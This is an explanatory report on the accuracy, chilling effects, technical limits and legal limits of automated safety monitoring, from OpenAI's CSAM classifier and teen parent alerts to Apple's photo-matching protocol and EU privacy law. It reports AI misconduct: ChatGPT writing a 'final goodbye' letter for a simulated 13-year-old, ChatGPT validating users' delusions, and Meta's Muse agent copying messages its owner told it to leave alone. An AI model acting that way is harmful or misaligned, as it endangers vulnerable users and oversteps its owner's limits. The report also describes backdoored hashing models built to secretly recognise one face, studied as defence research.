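A company can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for uncatalogued CSAM, including AI-generated images. Newsroom America reports that, based on a test on user-uploaded pictures, OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as much abuse. If 100 flags fall to 52 and the classifier finds the same amount of abuse, each flag is nearly twice as likely to be right.

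Results from three early partners give an idea of the classifier's absolute performance. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The fal figure measures how often alarms are right, and the SafetyKit figure measures how much abuse the tool catches. The ban rate measures neither, because a company can confirm a flag without closing the account. None of the three tests covered family photos on a private phone, where abuse is presumably much rarer than among flagged uploads to an image generator, so the formula gives a lower share of correct alarms.

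The classifier also missed a larger share of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught about 61% of these images, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high. OpenAI could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off score, but this would probably add false alarms about everyone.

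Outsiders know about this gap only because OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was trained and how well it works. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other makers of such classifiers publish none, so nobody can tell whether their tools are better or worse. The differences could be large. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train a model on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method can miss abuse if the child's face is out of view. It would probably also flag a medical photo of a toddler, since the photo contains both nudity and a young child.

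The new classifier is meant for companies with staff to check its results. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation gets free access only if it can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. A phone maker that wanted to hide abuse images without telling anyone could not count on the same accuracy, because its users would see the classifier's initial results with no reviewer to correct them.

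### Schools as a test of wider monitoring

Many American schools use software that scans pupils' documents, emails and searches on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or drugs. This is the closest existing comparison to a monitor that reads across a person's apps. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such product, Gaggle, raised more than 1,200 alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

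A third of the alerts therefore concerned something that officials took seriously, far more than the 0.9% in the invented example. Going by the formula, this is probably because Gaggle looks for several common problems at once, among teenagers, and its staff check many alerts before the school gets them. The district's results give some support to the follow-the-harm view, but they do not show that software could find a rare killer among millions of adults.

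A correct alarm can also do damage. In Polk County, Florida, the Associated Press found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental-health law. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but others may have needed a talk with a counsellor and instead had a frightening ride to hospital in a police car. We can't tell how many children were in each group from the number of alerts that officials accept.

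In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer and colleagues, 2023), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for better evidence. School staff told them about pupils whom nobody had known to be at risk until the software identified them. But the researchers found hardly any studies of how accurate the software was or whether it reduced suicide, although thousands of schools had bought it.

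### Alerts to parents that did not arrive

Promised monitoring can also miss obvious danger. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. The institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the system sent two alerts across 450 test prompts.

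OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. Many prompts can belong to one conversation, and not all 450 called for an alert, so the two alerts sent do not mean that the system catches 0.4% of teenagers in crisis. OpenAI's reviewers, who decide whether to send an alert, might also have recognised some of the prompts as tests. But parents would least expect the feature to send no alert after a child has openly talked about suicide.

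A second group reached a similar result in November. Its researchers posed as children, and ChatGPT almost never notified parents when the child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one conversation, the chatbot wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Oregon had sued OpenAI the week before, alleging among other things that it had misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

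Both groups campaign against the practices they test, and OpenAI knows much more about how the alerts work with real families. It could answer them by publishing how many alerts it sends and what share parents found justified. The tests still suggest that the number of harms a monitor covers is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. When OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders in August, it added a reason for using its software to examine teenagers' conversations, but the parents in the institute's test learned nothing from the change. Tom Siegel, who led those tests, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that he recommends teenagers not use ChatGPT for now.

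### Children identified and attacks stopped

The benefits of looking for child abuse are large and fairly well documented, although nobody can attribute most of them to a particular monitor. Company reports undoubtedly contributed to the thousands of British arrests and safeguarded children that Levy and Robinson cite, but the police also work from undercover operations, seized computers and complaints from families. OpenAI's *Using AI to Protect Children Online* (2026), an event description, credits Thorn's tools for the police with helping identify and rescue thousands of child victims worldwide. It gives no breakdown, and tools that help detectives study evidence they already hold are different from software that scans everyone's messages.

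Even so, the low share of useful reports in Ireland does not by itself discredit the system, because identifying one child can justify many wasted reports. When police trace a new image to a home, they may end abuse that would have gone on for years, and the child may have had no way to ask for help.

The evidence that monitoring stops attacks is much weaker. OpenAI says its referrals have helped to disrupt violent plots, but most of the publicly known cases are accusations not yet tested in court. Success is also hard to prove, since someone arrested before an attack might never have carried it out. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the US Secret Service studied 67 plots against schools that were foiled between 2006 and 2018. Most of the plotters had told others what they intended, and classmates often reported them. This supports the idea that attackers reveal their plans,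 perhaps including to a chatbot. But a classmate knows whether the speaker owns a gun and usually jokes like that, and a monitor may lack that information.

Narrow monitoring can also miss harm. In 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations users were having with ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. A wider search could have revealed the problem earlier. It would not have needed to identify anyone, because the main remedy was to change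 how the chatbot behaved, and anonymous totals would have been enough to show that this was necessary.

### Whether people stop asking for help

The formula assumes that people keep talking the same way after they learn about the monitor. If those in trouble become more guarded, the monitor detects fewer of them, and they may also lose help they would otherwise have received.

In a 1997 experiment published in JAMA, Carol Ford and colleagues played teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of those who heard either promise, 67% said they would return to that doctor, against 53% of those who heard none. The figure was 72% after the complete promise but only 62% after the one with exceptions. The visit was imaginary, and most of the teenagers were still willing to return, but a drop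 of ten percentage points is large if the exceptions are meant to protect them.

Surveys of people with more at stake give similar results. Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,462 survivors of partner abuse about laws that require some professionals to report it. About a third had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report what they said. The respondents had all contacted an American domestic violence hotline, so the survey left out anyone whom this fear had kept from calling.

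A clinic in Maryland saw the strongest effect among possible offenders. Fred Berlin and colleagues reported in 1991 that the number of undetected abusers who came forward on their own fell to zero after the state began requiring psychiatrists to report child abuse that patients disclosed in treatment. They found no increase in the number of abused children identified. This was a single clinic with few such patients, but the result suggests that OpenAI's new warnings may deter some people from seeking help. The warnings direct people who look for abuse material to specialist help, but also say that repeated attempts may lead to a report.

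Monitoring software has a milder version of the effect. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, 58% of pupils whose schools used such software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online. Some of what they held back was probably cruel or foolish, and teachers may be glad they did not share it, but the survey could not show how many pupils had held back a request for help.

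Nobody seems to have measured the effect on people who confide in an AI assistant. Two months after OpenAI disclosed that reviewers read some conversations, it estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, so well over a million people a week were still confiding in ChatGPT. Many of them had probably never heard about the reviewers. They might also have felt safe because OpenAI had said it would not report adults to the police for self-harm. If so, extending police referrals to suicide would deter some of the people it was meant to reach.

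## Technical designs that limit what a monitor can do

A company's promise to keep a monitor narrow lasts only as long as its managers want to keep it and can resist pressure. Engineers have therefore tried to build limits into the technology, so that widening a monitor takes work that other people might notice. None of these designs stops determined offenders from evading detectors that run on their own devices.

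### Apple's photo-matching protocol

Apple never ran its 2021 check for known CSAM in iCloud Photos, but the protocol remains one of the most thorough attempts to limit phone scanning with mathematics. Apple (2021) describes how it would have worked:

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo that is about to go to iCloud. Apple called its perceptual-hash algorithm NeuralHash.
2. The phone compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The encryption "blinds" the comparison, so the phone's owner cannot find out whether the photo matched.
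3. The phone uploads an encrypted "safety voucher" with every photo, whether or not it matched. The voucher contains a low-resolution copy of the photo.
4. Apple's servers try to open the vouchers. This works only if the account has enough matches, and then only for the photos that matched.

Opening the vouchers depends on secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing.

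Suppose the secret is 7 and recovering it should take two pieces. The phone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and uses points on the line as the pieces, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Someone who has only (1, 10) can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so the secret could be anything. Someone who also has (2, 13) can see the line rises by 3 at each step, so it must cross the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. To require three pieces, the phone uses a parabola, because two points are not enough to determine one. To require 30, it uses a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine. Real systems do the same calculation with remainders after division, so that a piece doesn't make some answers more likely than others.

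In Apple's design, the secret was a key for the account, and Apple could extract a piece of it from a voucher only if the photo matched the list. Apple would have needed 30 pieces, each from a different match, to work out the key and see the small copies of the matching photos, but no others. *The Private Set Intersection PSI Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) classifies this as a form of private set intersection, in which two parties find the items that their lists share without revealing the rest. Apple's version also required the overlap to reach a minimum size.

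Apple also wanted to avoid learning how many matches an account had below the threshold, so the phone would have replaced some vouchers with dummies that looked like matches. Apple said its servers could not tell the dummies from real matches below the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI* points to a probabilistic analysis that contradicts this. If the analysis is right, Apple might have been able to estimate the number of matches in an account, but not see the photos.

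#### The one-in-a-trillion claim

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be cautious, it assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate in the first test, and set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

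The arithmetic is correct if the mistakes are independent. At one false match per million photos, a library would need almost six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. The risk is this low mainly because of the 30-match threshold. If Apple had acted on a single match, an account with 10,000 photos would have had about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, under the same assumption.

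Mistakes may not be independent, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches at once. The one-in-a-trillion figure also covers only accidental matches, and people can cause false matches on purpose. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous programmers had made harmless images with the same fingerprints as other pictures. Apple planned to catch such images by checking a different fingerprint on its servers and then having people review the matches.

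#### Which parts of scope the protocol fixes

Of the system's limits, the threshold is the one the protocol enforces most firmly. The phone builds the 30-match threshold into the curve when it makes the vouchers, so Apple could not later have read the vouchers of an account with ten matches just by changing its policy. It would have had to release new phone software and make the phone process the old photos again.

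The protocol also limits who receives the result, since Apple gets nothing readable below the threshold. But Apple sets the rules for what happens after a reviewer confirms a match, and the mathematics does not enforce them. Every phone carries the same list, so Apple could not single out one person for a different search. However, only ordinary code limits the check to photos on their way to iCloud, so Apple could extend it to photos that people never upload.

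The restriction on which harm the system looks for is the weakest part of the design, because the cryptography works equally well with a list of abuse images or a list of protest posters. *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle*, a post on the computer-security blog Bentham's Gaze, says that the restriction to child sexual abuse material "is only a result of Apple's policy". This explains why Apple's security proofs did not settle the argument. According to *Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptography, hardly anyone questioned the proofs, and critics objected to other features of the plan.

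### Lists that the public can check

The list's main protection was Apple's rule that each entry come from two organisations in separate jurisdictions. To let others check that it had followed the rule, Apple promised to publish a short value calculated from each version of the encrypted list. Users could have compared this with the value shown in their phone's settings, and an auditor visiting Apple could have confirmed, without seeing any images, that the list contained only entries the organisations had in common.

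Such an audit would reveal an entry that Apple had added on its own, but not collusion between two organisations, which Apple relied on its human reviewers to catch.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three further checks for the public:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify that the phone uses the list they approved.
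- The company can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is on it.
- Users eventually receive a notification if the system falsely matched one of their pictures.

A journalist could use a proof of absence to check that phones were not scanning for the "Tank Man" photograph. Abelson and colleagues also complain that strangers may look at someone's innocent pictures. With the notification, the owner would at least find out. The researchers say their methods are practical and would work with existing designs such as Apple's. They also say that technology alone cannot fully resolve whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

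All these checks concern which harm the monitor looks for, except the notification, which makes mistakes harder to hide. They do not change who is monitored, what data is examined or how the results are used. A proof of absence is also useful only for pictures that somebody thinks to ask about.

#### A hidden search for one face

A clean list of fingerprints does not prevent misuse if someone has tampered with the software that makes them. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained ten fingerprinting models to do their normal job and also recognise one chosen person, different for each model. They compared these with ten ordinary models.

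| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New photos of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Edited copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| False matches per million ordinary pictures, using a list of a million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The models with a hidden target did their official job as well as models without one and raised no more false alarms overall, so their performance would not have made an auditor suspicious. They also didn't recognise faces in general. When the researchers compared new photos of other people with known photos of the same people, the models flagged only 0.5% of the new photos. Adding one picture to the list was enough to activate the hidden search, and that picture could look like an ordinary entry. The researchers used photos of dogs in place of illegal images for this part of the experiment. A single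 model could also look for ten people at once, although it then flagged only 51.3% of their new photos.

Apple wrote that NeuralHash was not a classifier and could not find features such as faces. That may have been true of NeuralHash, but Jain and colleagues show that a fingerprinting model can find such features.

Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker is a powerful insider who supplies the model, adds an entry to the list and can see the flagged pictures. A government might be in this position if it required companies to use its software and send it the matches. Under Apple's plan, the attacker would have needed help from Apple and from two child-safety organisations. The threshold of 30 matches would also have made the attack harder, because an account would have needed about 45 photos of the target, on average, to reach it. The experiment is a stronger argument against a scanner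 that a government provides than against one like Apple's.

An auditor could discover the hidden search by testing photos of the target, but would have to know who that is. People who suspect they are the target could not test their own photos under Apple's design, because the blinding that keeps the list secret also hides the results from them. A proof of absence might help if it covered their photos, but someone would have to request it. Nobody seems to have published a direct answer to the experiment since.

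Hooda (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested a cruder misuse: altering entries in the scanner's list so that phones flag pictures of a chosen place. With 5% of the list altered, this worked more than 40% of the time. Jain and colleagues cite a report that NCMEC's list has more than five million entries, so 5% would be more than 250,000, which would be much harder to hide than a single picture. Hooda also found that making a scanner better at catching altered copies of illegal images made it easier to misuse in this way. A company that improves its detector may therefore unintentionally weaken a limit on how it can be used.

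### Warnings with no reporting channel

The simplest way to limit who receives a result is to send it to nobody. Photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes can work this way, and so do the nudity warnings on iPhones. In 2021, Apple planned to deliver its nudity-detection model only as part of the operating system, not through separate updates.

Apple also pointed out that mistakes matter less when the system doesn't send automatic reports. If the model wrongly flags a picture and a teenager views it anyway, the teenager sees a harmless picture after an unnecessary warning. A local-only monitor can therefore use a lower threshold for flagging and catch more real cases.

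Because mistakes do little harm, the maker also has less reason to keep the monitor narrow. Apple has extended its warnings to more people, more kinds of data, and gore and violence, and this met little resistance because nobody but the user receives the results. A local-only design fixes who receives the results and rules out most punishments, but the maker can still change which harms the monitor looks for, the threshold for a warning, the people covered and the data examined.

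Even the limit on recipients is easy to remove in practice, because a phone is nearly always connected to the internet. Apple's alerts to parents, which it dropped before release, used the same model as the private warnings and only required the phone to send a message as well.

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered computer makers to install a program called Green Dam on every PC sold in the country. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues describe how it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Users needed to know what the program sent as well as what it blocked, and the official description did not tell them. The program was also so badly written that any website its users visited could take control of their computers.

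People who want monitoring to expand to cover whatever harms arise object that a warning alone brings nobody to help. Levy and Robinson's grooming detector leaves reporting to the potential victim. It therefore needs a reporting channel, and the software has to ensure that only the victim can open it. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for children who understand the danger.

### Servers that prove what they run

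Some requests are too hard for the model on a phone, so the phone has to send readable data to a larger model on a server. Ordinary cloud services give users no way to check what happens to that data. A company can say it keeps no logs, then add one while fixing a fault, and outsiders will not notice.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers meant to solve this problem through attestation. A security chip in the server produces a signed statement of which software the server is running. Apple publishes the fingerprints of approved software in a log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's statement against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running the listed software can read it.

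Apple's server deletes the request after answering. Apple left out the usual remote login tools and allows only a fixed set of statistics to leave the server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. Someone who took over one server would therefore struggle to direct a chosen person's requests to it.

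These rules would make it hard to copy OpenAI's way of monitoring ChatGPT. OpenAI needs a record of earlier chats, an account to report and employees who can read conversations. Apple's servers are supposed to provide none of these, so Apple could not start reporting users just by hiring reviewers. It would have to release different software and enter it in the log.

One gap is that the server sends its answer back to the phone, which has information about its owner. Apple could have the server flag certain answers and program the phone to report flagged answers, so the server's protection is only as good as the phone's.

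The log also shows outsiders only that the software has changed. To learn how it changed, they need the software itself, which Apple promised to publish within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update became available. Researchers might therefore know about a change for weeks before they could examine it.

#### The move to Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple said it would run part of the system on Google's computers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). This matters for assistants because Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these computers will handle the most demanding tasks, including those where an agent uses tools.

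Apple kept the same privacy requirements and added protections against tampering by others. It records every Google machine in the system in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. For parts that could leak users' data, security hardware from at least two independent companies proves which software is running. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google made the software underneath Apple's system open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

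Google should not be able to add a monitor on its own, because iPhones accept only server software that Apple has approved. Apple alone decides what to approve. Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the running system may have fallen short of the published design at first.

Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that its similar system protects personal information inside a sealed environment. When the system launched, Google said an outside auditor had validated the design and that it planned to allow deeper independent checks later. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the security company began its reviews in spring 2025, first of the overall architecture and then of selected parts. NCC Group (2025) examined the software log, administrators' access and whether a crash could expose private data, and noted several limits to its coverage.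 Trail of Bits, another security company, lists an entry on the system dated September 2026.

Such reviews can find faults that amateurs would miss, but they describe a system only as it was at the time. To detect function creep, somebody has to compare successive versions of the software, which is easier if those versions are public.

#### Tying data to a published purpose

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) comes closest to making a purpose enforceable by a computer. Before a phone sends data, it checks that a public log contains the rules for processing that data. The rules specify which programs may process the data and their exact settings. A separate service holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs.

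Suppose a company collects conversations to count how many people show signs of distress, and publishes a rule that permits only that count. If it later wants to list people who mention drugs, it needs a different program and a new rule, which outsiders can see in the log. The new program should not be able to decrypt conversations that phones sent under the old rule.

Some information could still leak. An attacker could submit invented data to make one real person's contribution stand out in a total, so the researchers add random noise to the results. Someone might also learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes to run, and work on that problem continues.

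Attestation mainly fixes who receives the data and makes it hard to target individuals. Publishing the processing rules also helps to fix which harm the monitor looks for, what threshold it uses and which data it examines, because the company can't change the rules secretly. But if a rule lets a model judge what counts as a threat, outsiders would see that the company had replaced the model but might not see how its judgments had changed.

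### Limits on the agent itself

A monitor inside an assistant can access only what the assistant can access. Abelson and colleagues recommend least privilege, the security rule that every program should have only the access it needs for its job. Jerry Saltzer and Mike Schroeder set out this rule in 1975. Phones already apply a version of it by keeping one app from reading another's data. An agent that works across apps weakens this separation, but working across apps is also what makes it useful.

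Narrow permissions can restore some of the limits on what an agent can access. To book a restaurant, an agent might need one evening in the calendar and access to a booking site, but not a year of messages. The operating system could grant this access for the task and withdraw it afterwards, instead of relying on the agent to give it up. Some agents on Chinese phones failed to do so.

How well a permission limits an agent also depends on what enforces it. Meta's Muse reportedly copied messages that its owner had told it to leave alone. An agent's model may fail to follow such an instruction, but an operating system can block the agent's access to the messages.

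What a monitor can do also depends on where it runs on the phone. Abelson and colleagues explain that a scanner inside one app can access only that app, and people can avoid it by using another. A scanner in the operating system could copy everything on the phone and turn on the microphone. Apple's photo check would have fallen between the two, as a component that ran only when a photo went to iCloud. A monitor in the operating system has far more access than it needs to look for one harm.

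#### Apps that refuse to be read

An app can request that the operating system hide its contents, as Signal does to keep its messages out of Recall's screenshots on Windows. This also protects people who write to the device's owner, which few other limits do, since those people can't change the owner's settings.

Letting apps refuse access to agents also has drawbacks. Screen readers for blind people rely on the same kind of access as some agents, so an app that blocks every program from reading its text may shut out disabled users. An app's maker might also block an agent to protect its own advertising, as critics suspected when WeChat and Taobao blocked the Doubao phone. An operating system could let the device's owner overrule the app, but this would remove the protection for everyone else in the conversation.

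#### Short retention and hardware switches

How long an assistant keeps its records determines how far back a new search can go. A company that keeps screenshots for 90 days can search the last three months as soon as it adds a new target, while one that keeps them for two days can search only those two days and whatever it records afterward.

A short retention limit on raw data can be misleading if the assistant also writes summaries, as OpenAI's Computer History does, because the summaries can contain the most revealing parts. A useful limit would also have to cover summaries, search indexes and the assistant's memory.

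A hardware switch is cruder but more dependable. Some laptops have one that cuts power to the microphone or camera, so software cannot turn it back on. An on-screen button does not give this protection because software controls it. Switching off the microphone also stops the assistant from picking up its owner's spoken requests, so people may leave the microphone on most of the time. The switch does not protect messages and files.

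Permissions, refusals and switches limit what data a monitor examines, and refusals can also limit whom it monitors. But once the agent may read some data, none of them controls which harm the monitor looks for, what threshold it applies, who receives a result or how the result is used. Abelson and colleagues mention an idea from telephone networks that could limit the number of people monitored. Police wiretapping equipment on those networks supports only a limited number of taps, so it cannot listen to everyone, whereas a monitor that ships on every phone has no such limit.

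The narrowest permissions also prevent some useful monitoring. A model can't warn a child about grooming if it isn't allowed to read the conversation. Parents might reasonably grant that access if the warning stays on the device, but refuse it if the monitor reports to a company.

### What a software update could undo

The strongest objection to nearly all these limits is that they are software, which the maker can replace. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over the server that delivered its updates and used it to replace the app on people's phones with a version that let them intercept messages.

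A government might also order a company to make the change. According to Bentham's Gaze, Britain could probably use a "technical capability notice" to make Apple change its photo check, and Apple would then have to comply or leave the market. Apple had not said which it would choose.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the main reply in an interview reported in MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). He said that because the matching happened on the phone, security researchers could inspect the software and spot any change that widened its scope. Apple also planned to deliver the list and the threshold only as part of the operating system, so changing either would have required updating everyone's phone.

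The designs differ in how much an update would have to change and who could notice.

| Limit | What someone would have to change | Who might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 30 matches | The phone's software, then the vouchers for old photos | Researchers, and users who check the published threshold |
| Verifiable list | The list and its published value, or the fingerprinting model | Auditors, though perhaps not if the change is hidden in the model |
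| No reporting channel | The phone's software | Researchers who inspect the software or what the phone sends |
| Attested servers | The server software and its entry in the log | Anyone who follows the log |
| Permissions and retention | The operating system or the agent's settings | The owner, if the phone asks again; otherwise researchers |
| Hardware switch | The device itself | The owner |

Some evidence supports Federighi's reply. Abelson and colleagues report that outsiders took barely two weeks to reconstruct NeuralHash from code already on iPhones. They present this as a weakness because it helped people attack the algorithm, but it also shows that researchers can find and study a scanner they know to look for. The case of SafetyCore is less encouraging, since some users noticed it only months after it was installed on their Android phones.

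Owners can notice a change to a monitor and still be unable to stop it. Apple announced that its child-safety filter would cover gore and violence, and the change went ahead. Owners can refuse an update, but they then miss its security repairs. Abelson and colleagues say a complex system may need dozens of these repairs each month, so refusing updates to avoid a monitor could leave the phone open to criminals.

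Still, customers, journalists and courts can object to a change they can see, and companies know this. When Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British customers in 2025, those customers knew they had lost it. A secret back door would have left them believing that Apple could not read their photos.

An update can change what a phone collects in the future, but it cannot recover screenshots that the assistant has deleted or names that a contact-tracing system never collected. Limits on collection and retention therefore still offer some protection after a company abandons them. A promise about how stored data will be used offers no protection once the company drops it, because the company can apply the new use to everything it already holds.

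The objection that an update can remove a monitor's limits applies least to hardware switches and most to an agent that takes its instructions from ordinary company servers. With such an agent, the company could change what the monitor looks for between one message and the next, and neither the phone's software nor a public log would show the change.

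## Legal rules that limit what a monitor may do

A company can undo most technical limits with a software update, but the law can penalize it for doing so. European rules restrict what companies may do with personal data, while the US Constitution mainly restricts the government. Nearly all of these rules predate assistants that can read a screen, so how they apply to a device-level agent is often open to interpretation.

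### Purpose limitation in Europe

Purpose limitation is the legal rule closest to a ban on function creep. Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a company judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider how closely the two are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption.

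If an assistant reads messages to suggest replies, and its maker then decides to scan them for threats and report any it finds, the scan would probably fail the test. The two purposes have little in common, messages can reveal a person's health or politics, and a mistake could send the police to someone's home. A warning that stays on the phone would be more likely to pass, because its consequences are milder.

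A company can skip the test if people consent to the new use, or if the use is based on a law that is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim such as preventing crime. Consent works badly for messages, since a phone's owner cannot consent for the friends who send them. Because of the exception for laws, the rule restrains a company acting alone much more than it restrains a legislature.

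In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta had listed sharing information with the police among the interests that justified its use of data. The court held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on this interest, because it is unrelated to the company's business, though a legal obligation could justify the same processing. The GDPR's preamble does accept that a company may report a possible crime in an individual case, but this fits an employee who comes across a threat better than a system built to search for threats.

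The rule has worked in some cases and not in others. After a server failure, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and kept it there until an outsider gained access and told the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected, but that Digi could not keep the copy after finishing that work.

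Companies write their own statements of purpose, and when a statement is broad, few new uses will fail the test. Europe's privacy regulators warned in 2013 that "IT-security purposes" is usually too vague without more detail, and "safety" presumably would be too.

### Consent before reading a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who stores or reads information on a person's phone or computer to get consent, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested or only serves to transmit a message. An assistant can therefore open its owner's calendar when the owner asks it to book dinner. Scanning the device for signs of crime isn't necessary for that booking, so the assistant's maker would have to ask for consent separately.

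The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidance on this rule in 2024. Under the guidance, software on a phone gives access to the phone's information when it sends the results of its analysis over a network. An alert sent to the software's maker would therefore fall under the rule, though a warning shown only on the screen may not.

Companies have often obeyed the consent rule in form only. In January 2022 the French data protection regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. People who favour extending monitoring to new harms object to the rule for a different reason: a child abuser will refuse consent.

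The directive's separate rule on the confidentiality of messages had more effect. When it began to apply to messaging apps in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for abuse material, and reports to NCMEC about the region dropped sharply. The scanning had been useful, and EU legislators responded the following summer with the temporary exemption for voluntary scanning. Both sides can cite this episode, since the rule did restrict a large company, but only until elected politicians lifted the restriction.

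In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would move the rule on reading personal data from devices into the GDPR and keep consent as the default, but add exceptions, including one for keeping a service or device secure. "Security" normally means protection against hackers, though a company might try to stretch it to cover safety monitoring. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data for companies that cannot identify the person concerned, which could matter for a monitor that keeps only scores or fingerprints. In February 2026 the EU's privacy regulators urged legislators to reject the narrower definition. The package can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

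### The ban on general monitoring duties

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. It carries over a rule from 2000 that has held up fairly well. In 2011 the Court of Justice rejected a Belgian music-rights society's demand that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. A few months earlier, Britain's High Court had ordered BT to block one website, Newzbin2, but had not required it to inspect all traffic.

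The court later accepted something closer to general monitoring. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, sued Facebook over an insulting post about her. In 2019 the court allowed national judges to order the removal of identical posts, and of posts with an equivalent meaning if software could find them. It regarded this as a specific duty because it concerned one insult, even though Facebook would have to compare everybody's posts with that insult to carry it out.

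The ban may not cover an assistant that runs on the owner's phone, because it protects services that carry or store other people's information. It also leaves companies free to monitor voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability merely because they look for illegal content in good faith. Britain has left the EU, so the ban does not restrict its plans for children's phones.

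### How European courts tightened and loosened the limits

In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of several users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was a disproportionate interference with private life because it could force a company to weaken security for all its users.

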